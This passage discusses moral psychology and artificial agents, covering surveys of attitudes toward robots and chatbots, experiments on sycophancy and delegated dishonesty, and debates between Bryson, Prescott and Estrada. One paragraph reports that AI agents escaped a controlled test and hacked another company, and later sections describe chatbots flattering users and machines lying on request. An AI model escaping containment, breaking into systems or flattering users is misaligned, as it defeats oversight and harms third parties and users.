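Whether a change agrees with a community's accepted norms is a factual question, separate from whether the change is morally correct. Judging moral correctness requires moral argument, and the tests above can help with that judgment but can't settle it.

A surgeon's loss of unease about cutting people open counts as learning, because her profession and the public accept it and it helps her treat people who have agreed to the operation. But this approval covers only the cutting. If she also stops noticing that a patient is terrified, or operates on people who don't need surgery, she has lost something she should have kept.

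A surgeon can also follow her profession's norms and be wrong. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors believed that newborns hardly felt pain and feared the drugs. In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during heart surgery had fewer complications afterwards. If a surgeon had learned to stay calm during operations without pain relief, her calm depended on a mistaken belief about what the babies could feel.

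The torturer's change agreed with the norms of his unit, but not with those that Greek courts applied when they convicted some of the dictatorship's torturers in 1975. The answer to the first question therefore depends on which community we ask about, but the answer to the second does not. Even if everyone in Greece had approved of torture, the prisoner would have been in just as much pain and had just as good a reason to object.

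## What people think about artificial agents and how experience changes it

Robots, chatbots and other artificial agents have given adults new things to feel uneasy about. Suppose a delivery robot knocks a cyclist off her bike, and a teenager then kicks the robot over. Bystanders may disagree about whether the robot deserves any blame for the accident, and about whether the teenager has wronged it. The first question is whether the robot is a moral agent, which can be responsible for what it does. The second is whether it is a moral patient, whose treatment matters for its own sake. Someone could blame the robot for the accident and still think that kicking it did not wrong it.

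### Perceived minds

Psychologists explain intuitions about artificial agents mainly by mind perception, the way people attribute minds to other beings and to things. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers varied along two dimensions, agency (the ability to plan, act and control oneself) and experience (the ability to feel things such as pain and fear). People thought God had a lot of agency and little experience, and the baby the reverse. They thought the robot had some agency and almost no experience. According to the theory, people hold something responsible if they think it can plan and act, and worry about harming it if they think it can feel.

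Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 American adults to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. Each person saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 of these and rated them from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39 (Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy) | 94 |
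| Experience | 5 (Roomba, a vacuum cleaner) | 17 (Jennie) | 97 |
| Moral agency | 23 (Roomba) | 55 (Tesla's Full Self-Driving car) | 94 |
| Moral patiency | 18 (Roomba) | 36 (Jennie) | 95 |

People rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. The AI system Cicero scored about as high for agency as a toddler, but one of the two agency questions was about self-control, which toddlers lack. All 14 AI systems scored lower than an ant for moral patiency.

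The theory explains much of this. Systems that seemed more able to feel scored higher for moral patiency, and perceived experience mattered more than twice as much for that score as perceived agency. But Cicero had the highest score for agency and a fairly low one for moral agency, while people held the Tesla about as responsible as a chimpanzee. One reason may be that half of the moral agency score came from a question about how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person. People may have been thinking about how terrible a car crash is.

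People also blame artificial agents less than they blame humans for the same act. Ladak and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants put some blame on a robot for deciding to use a fertilizer that polluted groundwater, but less than they put on a person or a corporation for the same decision.

### What people want artificial agents to do

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) found that people dislike letting machines make moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, mainly because they think machines can't fully think or feel. But *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI more favourably than humans when the job was to apply moral rules that somebody else had made. In that job, the lack of a human mind counts in a machine's favour, because people don't expect software to have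 ulterior motives. A human inspector who checks a clothing factory for child labour, by contrast, might want to please the sales department.

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of what people find acceptable. In it, 589 American adults each rated 12 items from a list of 100, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons scored lowest, at 1.31. Letting it sentence criminals without human review scored 1.85, and having a romance with a robot scored 1.89.

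The last two came out surprisingly close, given that a bad sentence can ruin someone else's life and a robot romance mostly affects the person who has it. People disliked them for different reasons. Of those who rated the sentencing item, 91 per cent called it risky. Only 42 per cent called the romance risky, but 97 per cent called it unnatural.

Eriksson and colleagues could predict 91 per cent of the variation in the items' average ratings from how many people called each one risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or bad for accountability. This figure probably exaggerates how well these qualities explain the judgments, because someone who already objects to a practice may tick every criticism. When the researchers gave equal weight to the descriptions given by people who approved and by people who disapproved, the figure fell to 47 per cent.

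### How people think they may treat artificial agents

Twenty of the 100 items concerned what people do to AI systems, including these six.

| Treatment | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 |
| An organization shutting down a system that claims to be conscious and asks to continue | 5.24 |
| Deleting an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 |
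| Lying to an assistant about one's preferences to change its recommendations | 3.89 |
| Regularly insulting a voice assistant | 2.82 |
| A company giving a system false training data to bias its results | 1.50 |

Only about 70 people rated each item, so small differences mean little. Eriksson and colleagues see a paradox in people wanting to be polite to a system they would happily switch off. But people may not believe a chatbot that claims to be conscious. Thanking it takes little effort, and they may do it out of habit or because they don't want to become rude.

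People may also object to one of these treatments for reasons other than concern for the AI. False training data harms whoever relies on the results. Someone who hears a neighbour swearing at a voice assistant every morning may think badly of the neighbour without feeling sorry for the device.

One way around this difficulty is to ask people to assume that the AI can feel. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers to do this in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. The typical member of the public saw a 5 per cent chance that some AI system already had it, and the typical researcher saw a 1 per cent chance. For 2100, the figures were 60 and 70 per cent.

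Both groups then said what should follow if they were confident that a system had such experience. Large majorities wanted it to be accountable for its actions and to behave honestly and fairly. More people agreed than disagreed that it would deserve respect and legal protection, but few wanted it to vote or run its own life. Opinion was split on whether to protect its welfare for its own sake, and support was closer to the level for protecting businesses than for protecting animals.

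Ladak and colleagues found that AI systems that seemed more able to feel scored higher for moral agency. This conflicts with the simplest version of mind perception, in which an ability to feel should earn a being protection more than duties. Perhaps people think a being has to know what pain is like before it can properly answer for causing it.

Most members of the public told Dreksler and colleagues that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books, but most researchers did not. As software gets better at such work, people who think this will have to decide either that the software feels something or that it isn't really doing the job.

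The longest-running survey on the subject is the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the third wave, from November and December 2024. In a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults, 17 per cent believed that sentient AI (AI with feelings) already existed, and another 38 per cent were unsure. Two-thirds wanted to ban the development of sentient AI. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025, but the institute, an American research group, does not seem to have published the results.

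In 2024 the researchers also asked the questions of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. This group expressed less moral concern for AI (2.51 against 2.94 on the survey's index), and only 11 per cent thought sentient AI existed. Ladak's and Eriksson's teams both recruited through Prolific, so Americans in general may care somewhat more about AI systems than those two studies suggest.

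### Opinion after the incidents of summer 2026

All these surveys came before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. Polls since then have mostly asked about danger and regulation. None of the published results seems to show whether people blame the agents themselves, or whether they care more or less about how we treat AI.

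The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Thirty-nine per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. If the two polls were similar in size, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. About 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

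Most people also want development to slow down. In a later poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from mid-September, reports as its headline finding that Americans would slow development but not stop it.

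Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to addressing blame. Although 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, they were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. Americans therefore seem to fear the people behind AI more than AI itself, even after an incident in which software broke into a company's systems. But people can fear something without holding it responsible, as they do with floods.

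### Children, adults and people with experience of AI

Children attribute more of a mind to robots than adults do. Madeline Reinecke, Matti Wilks and Paul Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, report three experiments with just over 400 people in all. In the second, children attributed more mental life to robots than adults did and thought robots were more vulnerable to harm. In the third, young children were more willing than older children and adults to say that a robot could have experiences such as hunger, and they gave robots more moral standing.

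Like the difference between children and adults over pigs, this could be a cohort effect, because nobody followed the children as they grew up. Many of today's six-year-olds have talked to a voice assistant since before they could read, whereas most forty-year-olds first used one as adults. If the children change their minds, they may only be learning about machines. A child who learns that robots don't get hungry can stop worrying about feeding one without becoming less kind.

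Comparisons of adults with more and less experience of AI have a different problem, which is that people tend not to do things they object to, so a link between experience and acceptance may not mean that experience made people more accepting. Eriksson and colleagues found that people who had used AI more were more accepting of the practices on the study's list, but the correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences between people. Experience of a particular practice usually predicted acceptance of that practice better, especially in private life, where the typical correlation was 0.34.

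Experts' opinions are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that 33 per cent of people who work with AI viewed its long-term impact favourably, compared with 10 per cent of the public. People who thought AI would be a disaster would be less likely to work with it.

The Sentience Institute's data are mixed on whether people with more experience of AI express more or less moral concern for it. Among Prolific participants, 64 per cent had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 per cent of the national sample, and the Prolific group expressed less concern. The two groups also differed in religion, politics and education, but the researchers could not explain most of the gap in concern even after adjusting for many such differences. However, Pauketat and colleagues also found that people who read and watched more about AI tended to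 express more concern for it.

Surveys in different years can show how the views of the public as a whole have changed. The Sentience Institute made 93 comparisons between its 2021 and 2023 surveys, a period when ChatGPT was becoming famous, and nine showed a significant change. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), who analysed both surveys, describe the public's concern for AI welfare as surprisingly high, and Pauketat adds that it rose over the period. Support for banning sentient AI rose from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024.

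One answer moved the other way, as the share of people who told the Sentience Institute that sentient AIs would deserve respect fell from 75 per cent in 2021 to 71 per cent in 2023. The institute recruits a national sample for each wave, so these figures can't show how many people changed their minds.

Researchers have to test the same people more than once to find out whether individuals change. Ladak and colleagues summarize the quickest such test, which took minutes. People thought ChatGPT had more agency and more experience after they had seen its answers to three short prompts. This suggests that first impressions change easily, but it doesn't show that the changes last.

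A few researchers have followed users for longer, mostly to study companionship. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people chatted with the same bot weekly for a month and described it after each conversation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) can better show cause and effect because the researchers randomly assigned people to a companion chatbot or a comparison group. They surveyed participants for 21 days and again four weeks later. Of the 183 people who began, 155 finished and 133 answered the last survey.

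Longer studies lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. Only 439 replied to a follow-up about a year later, and 108 of those had given up chatbots. That study was about well-being, but one on moral concern would have the same problem, since people who no longer care about their chatbot may not bother to answer questions about it. Nobody seems to have asked the same adults, years apart, what they think they owe artificial agents or what they would blame those agents for.

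### Using AI and one's own conscience

Artificial agents may also change how people feel about their own conduct. Nils Köbis, who worked on the bribery game described earlier, tested this with colleagues in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw a die roll and reported the result, and they earned more money for reporting a higher number. When they reported the roll themselves, about 95 per cent were honest.

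Other participants had a machine report for them. Some had to write rules stating which number it should report for each roll, and about 75 per cent of them told it to be honest. Others only set a goal, somewhere between maximizing accuracy and maximizing profit, and between 12 and 16 per cent of them chose full honesty.

The people who set a goal never had to write "if it's a one, report a six". They could think of the lie as the machine's, which fits what Bandura called displacement of responsibility. But Köbis and colleagues measured what people did, not how guilty they felt. Some participants may also have taken a dial marked "profit" as permission to choose profit. And because each method had its own participants, the experiment shows that some arrangements make cheating easier, not that anyone's conscience weakened. Someone who turned the dial to profit might have been honest if they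 had reported the die rolls themselves.

An experiment on flattery bears more directly on compunction. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 chatbots with human advisers. The chatbots endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving or hurting someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again.

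Cheng and colleagues measured the effect immediately after one exchange, but it could build up over time because people go back to a chatbot that takes their side. Their comparison group also received replies from a chatbot, only less flattering ones, so we can't tell whether flattery from a machine does more harm than flattery from a friend who always blames the other person.

Two experiments from 2026 looked for lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated how wrong eight immoral acts were and how much punishment they deserved. They talked to a chatbot about four of the acts, and in the other four rounds about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again straight afterwards and at a later follow-up. The neutral conversations controlled for the effect of answering twice,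 and the researchers conclude that the changes lasted.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 124 people judged a set of moral dilemmas alone. A week later, some of them discussed the dilemmas with a language model that the researchers had given a particular moral outlook. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas alone again. As the title suggests, the researchers think such models can shift people's morality. But the participants only judged acts on a screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would feel differently about something they had done. A human might be just as persuasive, since some doorstep conversations have had effects that lasted for months.

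Chatbots have also given people something new to feel guilty about. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) surveyed Americans in May 2026 and found that 39 per cent of chatbot users said using them sometimes felt like cheating, while 51 per cent felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has good reason to feel this way, but someone who asks for help with a birthday message probably doesn't. If repetition weakens this unease as it seems to weaken other kinds, the same users should report less of it in a few years. It could also fade because schools and employers decide what is allowed.

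### Delacroix's conjecture about moral capacities

The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix fears that people could slowly lose the ability to question their own moral practices. In *Taking Turing by Surprise?*, and later in her book *Habitual Ethics?* (2022), she starts from the idea that people get through most moral situations on habit. This is usually harmless, because now and then something surprises them and makes them question what they do. But people increasingly use software that spares them the effort of moral decisions, so they have fewer such surprises, and their "moral muscles" could waste away.

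An official who decides whether families qualify for emergency housing might spend years reading every file, sometimes telephoning a family when a detail bothers her enough. Then a program starts recommending decisions, and she approves them. On Delacroix's account, she could keep all her principles but gradually lose the ability to notice when a case calls for them, which Rest called sensitivity. Delacroix wants designers to build systems that regularly jolt users into thinking again.

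Handing decisions over to software may dull people's moral sensitivity, but this is a conjecture, because nobody seems to have measured it before and after. The nearest evidence comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths 28 per cent of the time before it was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, so something else may have caused the drop, and spotting a growth isn't a moral skill. But the result suggests that experienced people can get worse at noticing things within months.

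The housing official might also improve. If the program handles the straightforward files, she has more time to phone families with difficult cases. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls the loss of such abilities "moral deskilling", thinks technology could also help people develop them. Much may depend on whether the official still sees the difficult cases.

Many people share Delacroix's worry. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a national poll in which 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The poll is weak evidence that people will lose this ability, because 50 per cent of respondents said AI was good for them but only 42 per cent said it was good for society, and people have long thought that everyone else's morals were getting worse.

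A housing department could test the conjecture by first introducing the program in a randomly chosen half of its offices. After a year, staff from all the offices would work through the same files without the program. A few files would contain a detail that ought to trouble a careful reader, such as a child who has stopped attending school, and the researchers would count how many people in each group phoned someone about it.

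## Whether public intuitions about artificial agents track accepted norms

In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, Americans on average disapproved of regularly insulting a voice assistant but accepted deleting an AI companion that asks not to be "killed". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks legislators should not treat such reactions as evidence of what people owe artificial agents, because the reactions depend on how much people identify with a machine, and a manufacturer can change that by adding a pair of eyes.

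### Bryson's argument

*Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (Bryson, 2016) starts from the idea that human ethics evolved along with human societies. If so, people's feelings about who matters reflect what helped their ancestors live together, and that history did not prepare them for robots. Bryson points out that people will treat even a plush toy as if its welfare mattered. She doesn't trust such feelings as a guide to what we owe machines, and she expects people who sell robots or weapons to exploit them. For example, a company that rents out companion robots could make them whimper when a subscription is about to run out.

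Bryson also argues that nobody can discover the right place for robots in society, because people design both the robots and the rules. A dog's owner has to adapt to what the dog needs, but an engineer can build a robot that doesn't mind being left alone. She wants a moral system to be coherent and to change existing norms as little as possible, so she would rather avoid building machines we have obligations to than change our norms to accommodate them.

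This assumes that engineers know how to avoid building something that suffers. Bryson thinks they do, because existing machines play chess and do arithmetic without suffering. Someone who suspects that a chatbot might have experiences won't accept that argument, and no agreed test exists to settle the question.

Bryson (2010) warns that people who treat robots as peers will assign responsibility and resources badly. Her examples are customers who give a robot resources their children or parents need, and citizens who blame a robot for needless deaths in a war when they should blame a politician. The politician would benefit from what Bandura called displacement of responsibility.

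### Identification and experience of AI

Bryson developed her account of identification with Philip Kime. In *Just Another Artifact* (1998), they argued that people feel obliged to anything they would feel bad about somebody hurting or damaging. People feel this only towards things they see as somewhat like themselves, so the feeling is usually strongest towards themselves and their families, and weaker towards neighbours and strangers. But people have long defined themselves by what separates them from other animals, above all language and reason. A machine that uses language can therefore seem more like us than a dog does, although the dog shares far more of our emotional life.

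*Just an Artifact* (Bryson and Kime, 2011) uses the same idea to explain exaggerated fears of AI. People want power, so they assume that any intelligent machine will want it too. Yet the chess computer Deep Blue could beat almost anyone at chess, even though its program didn't represent power or human society.

Neither paper says that adults gain or lose compunction over time, and neither reports data on the question. The closest is Bryson and Kime's proposal that schoolchildren build AI "portraits" of themselves and their friends. A portrait might sound like the child and claim to like the same things, but the child would know that people controlled what it did. Bryson and Kime hoped that children would then tell an AI from a friend as easily as they tell a painting from a friend. If they are right, direct experience of AI should make misplaced compunction fade, but this is an inference,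 and Bryson and Kime describe their 1998 paper as mainly speculative.

Machines have also become much better with language since then. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a human and with the language model GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a character. They picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. A child who builds a portrait sees how it works, but an adult who talks to a companion app every night mostly experiences the likeness that Bryson and Kime called superficial. Experience could therefore weaken or strengthen people's sense of obligation, which may be why survey results differ on whether experience goes with more or less concern for AI.

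### What Dennett, Brooks and Prescott propose

Bryson attributes the view that intuition should determine our obligations to robots to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and later also to the psychologist Tony Prescott, but all three make weaker claims than this.

Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) is mainly about predicting behaviour. Supposing that a chess computer wants to win helps people guess its next move, whatever is going on in its circuits, but it doesn't mean they owe the computer anything. Dennett's 1976 essay "Conditions of Personhood" is closer to the view Bryson describes. It suggests that being a person depends partly on others treating you as one, but it also gives other conditions, including language and a kind of self-consciousness. In 2023 Dennett called for a ban on "counterfeit people", meaning software that passes itself off as human,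 because people can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person. By then he had much the same worry as Bryson.

In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), Brooks writes that he can regard his children as machines made of biomolecules and still love them unconditionally. He expects people to develop a similar attitude toward robots, first empathizing with them and eventually granting them respect and rights. This is mostly a forecast of how attitudes will change. It supports relying on intuition only if the change would also be an improvement, which Brooks would need to argue separately.

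In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) criticizes the Principles of Robotics, a set of British guidelines that Bryson helped write. The guidelines describe robots as tools and products. Prescott thinks this description fails to distinguish what robots are from how people see them, and that the two can combine in four ways.

| | People see robots as tools | People see robots as having minds |
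|---|---|---|
| **Robots are only tools** | The main danger is deceptive design | People may grow attached to robots, or see suffering where there is none |
| **Robots have significant mental capacities** | People may cause suffering without noticing | People have to learn to live alongside a new kind of being |

According to Prescott, the guidelines deal only with the top left-hand box. He doubts that people will stay in that box, however plainly a robot looks like a machine. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and nearly everyone described the shapes as if they were people with motives. Prescott adds that viewers can feel for a triangle without being fooled, as they can with a character in a play.

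He concludes that ethics should take account of how people see robots. If the owners of a robot dog mourn it when it breaks, for instance, the manufacturer should consider their grief. He doesn't say that their grief shows what they owed the dog, and the bottom left-hand box shows why he couldn't say this about intuition in general. If a robot could suffer and everyone saw it as a tool, people who made it suffer would have the intuition that they were doing no harm.

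Prescott declares that he is a director of a company that develops companion robots, so he has the kind of interest Bryson warns about. But warning that robots might suffer unnoticed is unlikely to help sell them. The two disagree mainly about psychology. Bryson thinks good design can get most adults to make informed decisions about robots, while Prescott expects the appearance of life to affect people whatever they know.

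### Asking the public

Lima and Cha (2021), in *Descriptive AI Ethics*, argue that researchers should survey the public before deciding who is responsible for what AI systems do. They address the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody can fairly be blamed for harm caused by a system that taught itself to behave in ways nobody could predict. They think philosophers should suggest hypotheses for surveys to test, then use the answers to refine their theories.

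Lima and Cha argue that the people an AI system might harm should have a say in the rules. Companies, they note, have reasons to ignore the public and to use their own systems to avoid liability. Lima and Cha share Bryson's suspicion of companies but draw the opposite conclusion, that we should consult people's intuitions before companies write the rules for them. Consulting intuitions works only if companies haven't already shaped them. If people have grown fond of a robot because its maker designed it to be lovable, a survey will measure the effect of that design.

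Surveys can also find contradictory reactions that the public has to resolve, because no rule could satisfy both. For example, Lima and Cha describe research in which people wanted to punish automated systems while recognizing that punishment would be impossible or wouldn't work.

Estrada (2020), in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, thinks that Bryson's own premises support the intuitions Bryson distrusts. If obligation comes from identification, people who identify with machines would seem to have some obligation to them. Estrada asks why their feelings shouldn't count as evidence that our obligations are evolving. Bryson and Kime say that people overestimate what machines can do, but Estrada replies that sports fans overestimate their team without being wrong to support it.

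The comparison works for loyalty but not for compunction. A fan can stay loyal after admitting that the team is hopeless. But if someone refuses to switch off a robot because doing so would hurt it, that reason holds only if the robot can feel.

Estrada also infers what people are obliged to do from what makes them feel obliged. Bryson and Kime invite this inference by treating ethics largely as a means of holding society together, but people's feelings of obligation can differ from their actual obligations. Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim led him to do the right thing because Jim was a person with a great deal to lose, whereas the same sympathy for the raft would not have meant that Huck owed it anything.

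Estrada is more persuasive when he questions whether concern for machines has to leave less for people. Bryson and Kime compare AI with the *Mona Lisa*, whose protection uses money that could have gone to medicine. Estrada suggests that looking after art may make a society more stable and empathetic, and that empathy with machines might do the same. Sympathy for a robot may not reduce sympathy for people in the way that money spent on a robot leaves less for a hospital. Neither side offers much of the evidence needed to settle this.

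Estrada objects more broadly to always putting human interests first, which he calls "human supremacy" in a deliberate analogy with white supremacy. He says he is objecting to ranking beings by type, not comparing robots' experiences with those of oppressed people. Bryson had called her 2010 chapter "Robots should be slaves", and Estrada reports that she later apologized for the wording. A person can agree that type shouldn't matter in itself and still give robots no weight, on the grounds that they can't feel anything.

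### Whether mistreating machines hardens people

Kant believed that people have no direct duties to animals, yet he condemned cruelty to them. In his lectures on ethics he considers a man who has his old dog shot because it can no longer earn its keep. The man doesn't wrong the dog, in Kant's opinion, but he damages his own humanity, because people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people. A similar argument about machines goes as follows:

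1. A humanlike machine arouses some of the reactions that a person would, such as pity when it cries out.
2. Someone who mistreats it has to suppress or ignore those reactions.
3. Doing this repeatedly weakens the same reactions towards people.
4. People whose reactions have weakened treat others worse.

If all this is true, we owe it to one another not to mistreat humanlike machines, even if the machines feel nothing.

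There is good evidence that people feel compunction about mistreating machines. Built In's *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, an extract from a book by the robot ethicist Kate Darling, describes children who held a Barbie doll and a Furby, a furry talking toy, upside down. They put the Furby down sooner. One child said they "kind of felt guilty in a sort of way", and another remarked that it was only a toy, "but still". At a workshop in 2013, Darling asked adults to play with robot dinosaurs and then destroy them. They refused until she threatened to have all the robots destroyed, and then someone took a hatchet to one.

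These reactions are not evidence that suppressing them makes anyone more callous towards other people. *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature* discusses whether kicking a robot dog could make people more likely to kick a real one, and compares this with the unresolved debate about violent video games. In the longer experiments on games, adults' responses to other people's pain did not weaken. Kicking a robot may have a different effect, because the robot is physically present and the person actually kicks it.

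Research on animals is closer to Kant's claim but hard to interpret. Arnold Arluke and colleagues (1999) compared 153 people accused of animal cruelty in Massachusetts with 153 of their neighbours. The accused were about five times as likely to have a record of violent crime. But they were no more likely to have been cruel to animals before their other offences than after them, as we would expect if the same people tend to do both. Amy Fitzgerald and colleagues (2009) found that American counties with more slaughterhouse workers had more arrests for violent crime, even compared with counties that had similar industries. Their figures don't show who committed the crimes, so the slaughterhouse workers may not have been responsible.

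Robot experiments raise the same question about cause and effect. In 2015, Darling and two colleagues asked people to hit a small robotic bug with a mallet, and found that more empathetic people hesitated longer when the robot had a name and a story. Someone who smashes robots without hesitating may therefore have been callous already. To find out whether smashing robots changes people, researchers would have to randomly assign volunteers to mistreat lifelike or plain machines for some months and then see how they treated other people, which nobody seems to have done.

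People can also suppress a reaction in one setting and keep it in others, as some surgeons and slaughterhouse workers seem to. So the third step is the weakest, though it may hold for people who mistreat a machine because they enjoy its cries.

Bryson calls this the best argument she knows against her position. She replies that we can avoid the danger without being kind to machines, if we build them so that nobody mistakes them for people. She cites the fourth of the Principles of Robotics, under which robots should have transparent workings and should not have a deceptive appearance. Owners should be able to find out a robot's goals and how intelligent it is. The robot doesn't have to keep reminding them that it is a machine, because some therapeutic robots work by seeming like companions.

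If Prescott is right, people will pity even a plain robot, so transparency won't remove the first step of the argument. It could still help with the third step, because knowing that nobody gets hurt may keep people's reactions to real pain intact, as it may for players of violent games. Bryson's proposal therefore depends on whether suppressing pity you know is misplaced weakens pity for people. The experiment with lifelike and plain machines could also test this.

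### How a compunction could fade without an argument

Even if people's intuitions agree with a norm now, they may not agree with it for long. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 60 per cent of adults would feel uneasy about letting a chatbot pose as a human when it answers their customers. Each year, 2 per cent of those who don't feel this way start to, perhaps after a chatbot has fooled them. In the same year, 8 per cent of those who do feel it stop, perhaps because they use such chatbots every day at work. If *p* is the share who feel the compunction this year, *g* the rate of gain and *l* the rate of loss, next year's share is

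*p* + *g*(1 − *p*) − *lp*

After one year the share is 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.40 − 0.08 × 0.60, or 0.56. The share stops falling when as many people gain the compunction as lose it, so that *g*(1 − *p*) = *lp*. Solving for *p* gives *g*/(*g* + *l*), which here is 0.02/0.10, or 0.20. The gap between the current share and 0.20 shrinks by a tenth each year.

| Years from the start | Share who feel the compunction |
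|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 25% |
| Eventually | 20% |

Nobody in this example has argued that businesses may deceive their customers. The final share of people who feel uneasy doesn't depend on the starting share, so a society that started at 95 per cent would also end up at 20 per cent. Real rates wouldn't stay constant. If people take their cue from those around them, for example, they might lose the compunction faster as it becomes rarer.

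The norm might survive for a while, since people can keep endorsing a standard after breaking it stops bothering them. But if their endorsement faded along with their unease, fewer than half would endorse the norm after three years, and it would no longer count as accepted. Intuitions and accepted norms would then agree again, but only because the norms had changed to match the intuitions.

Yearly polls of different people could easily miss which rates were behind the change. If *g* and *l* were both 0.20, the share would also fall from 60 to 56 per cent in the first year, but it would then level off at 50. After two years, it would differ from the share under the original rates by about one percentage point, too little for a poll of a thousand people to detect. After five years, it would be 51 per cent, compared with 44 per cent under the original rates.

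### Settled, conflicting and missing norms

An intuition tracks a norm only if it would change when the norm changed or when the facts the norm concerns changed. What this requires depends on whether a settled norm exists.

Suppose a man has a program send out ten thousand invoices for work he never did. The norm against fraud already covers this, because the victims lose their money whether he or the program writes the invoices. People's intuitions track the norm if they condemn him as much as they would if he had typed each invoice himself, and stop condemning him when they learn a company had hired him to test its accounts department. Their compunction about their own conduct may be less reliable. In the experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated much more when they could leave the lying to a machine.

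The man is harder to judge if he only told the program to raise revenue and it came up with the invoices itself. Bryson compares this kind of case to that of a dog that kills a child. The owner isn't guilty of murder but may be guilty of negligence. So a norm against careless supervision already exists, and people who blame only the software are not tracking it.

Sometimes two accepted norms conflict. A care home might give a robot cat to a woman with dementia, who believes it is alive. Most people think it is wrong to deceive vulnerable people and right to comfort them. No single verdict tracks both norms, so disagreement about the cat doesn't show that anyone's intuitions are faulty. But each person's judgment can still respond to what the norms protect. It should be harsher if the woman would feel humiliated to learn the truth, and milder if nothing else calms her. A judgment that depends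 only on how soft the cat's fur is tracks neither norm.

There may also be no norm to track. Few people have had to decide whether to delete a companion program that generates requests to keep running, and they can hardly know what others expect. If there is no norm, people who say in a survey that deleting the program is acceptable can't be tracking one. Their intuitions could still depend on facts, such as whether the program can suffer, if anyone knew them.

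Public intuitions about artificial agents may help to create norms. Estrada cites Darling's observation that laws in the United States protect horses but not cows from being eaten, although little in the animals' biology could justify the difference. Those laws seem to have followed people's affections. If the same happened with robots, a later survey might find that intuitions and norms agreed, but this would not be evidence that the intuitions had been right.

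Researchers could find out which situation they are dealing with by asking people what they do, what they approve of and what they think others approve of. If most people endorse a rule but think others don't, publishing the results might be enough to make the rule an accepted norm.

### How to test for tracking

Researchers could test whether people respond to a robot's appearance or its capacities by varying each separately. They might describe a robot with either a face or a plain metal casing, and say that engineers have established either that it can feel pain or that it can't. Everything else, including the robot's behavior, would stay the same across the four versions. Each participant would read one version and rate how wrong it would be to smash the robot.

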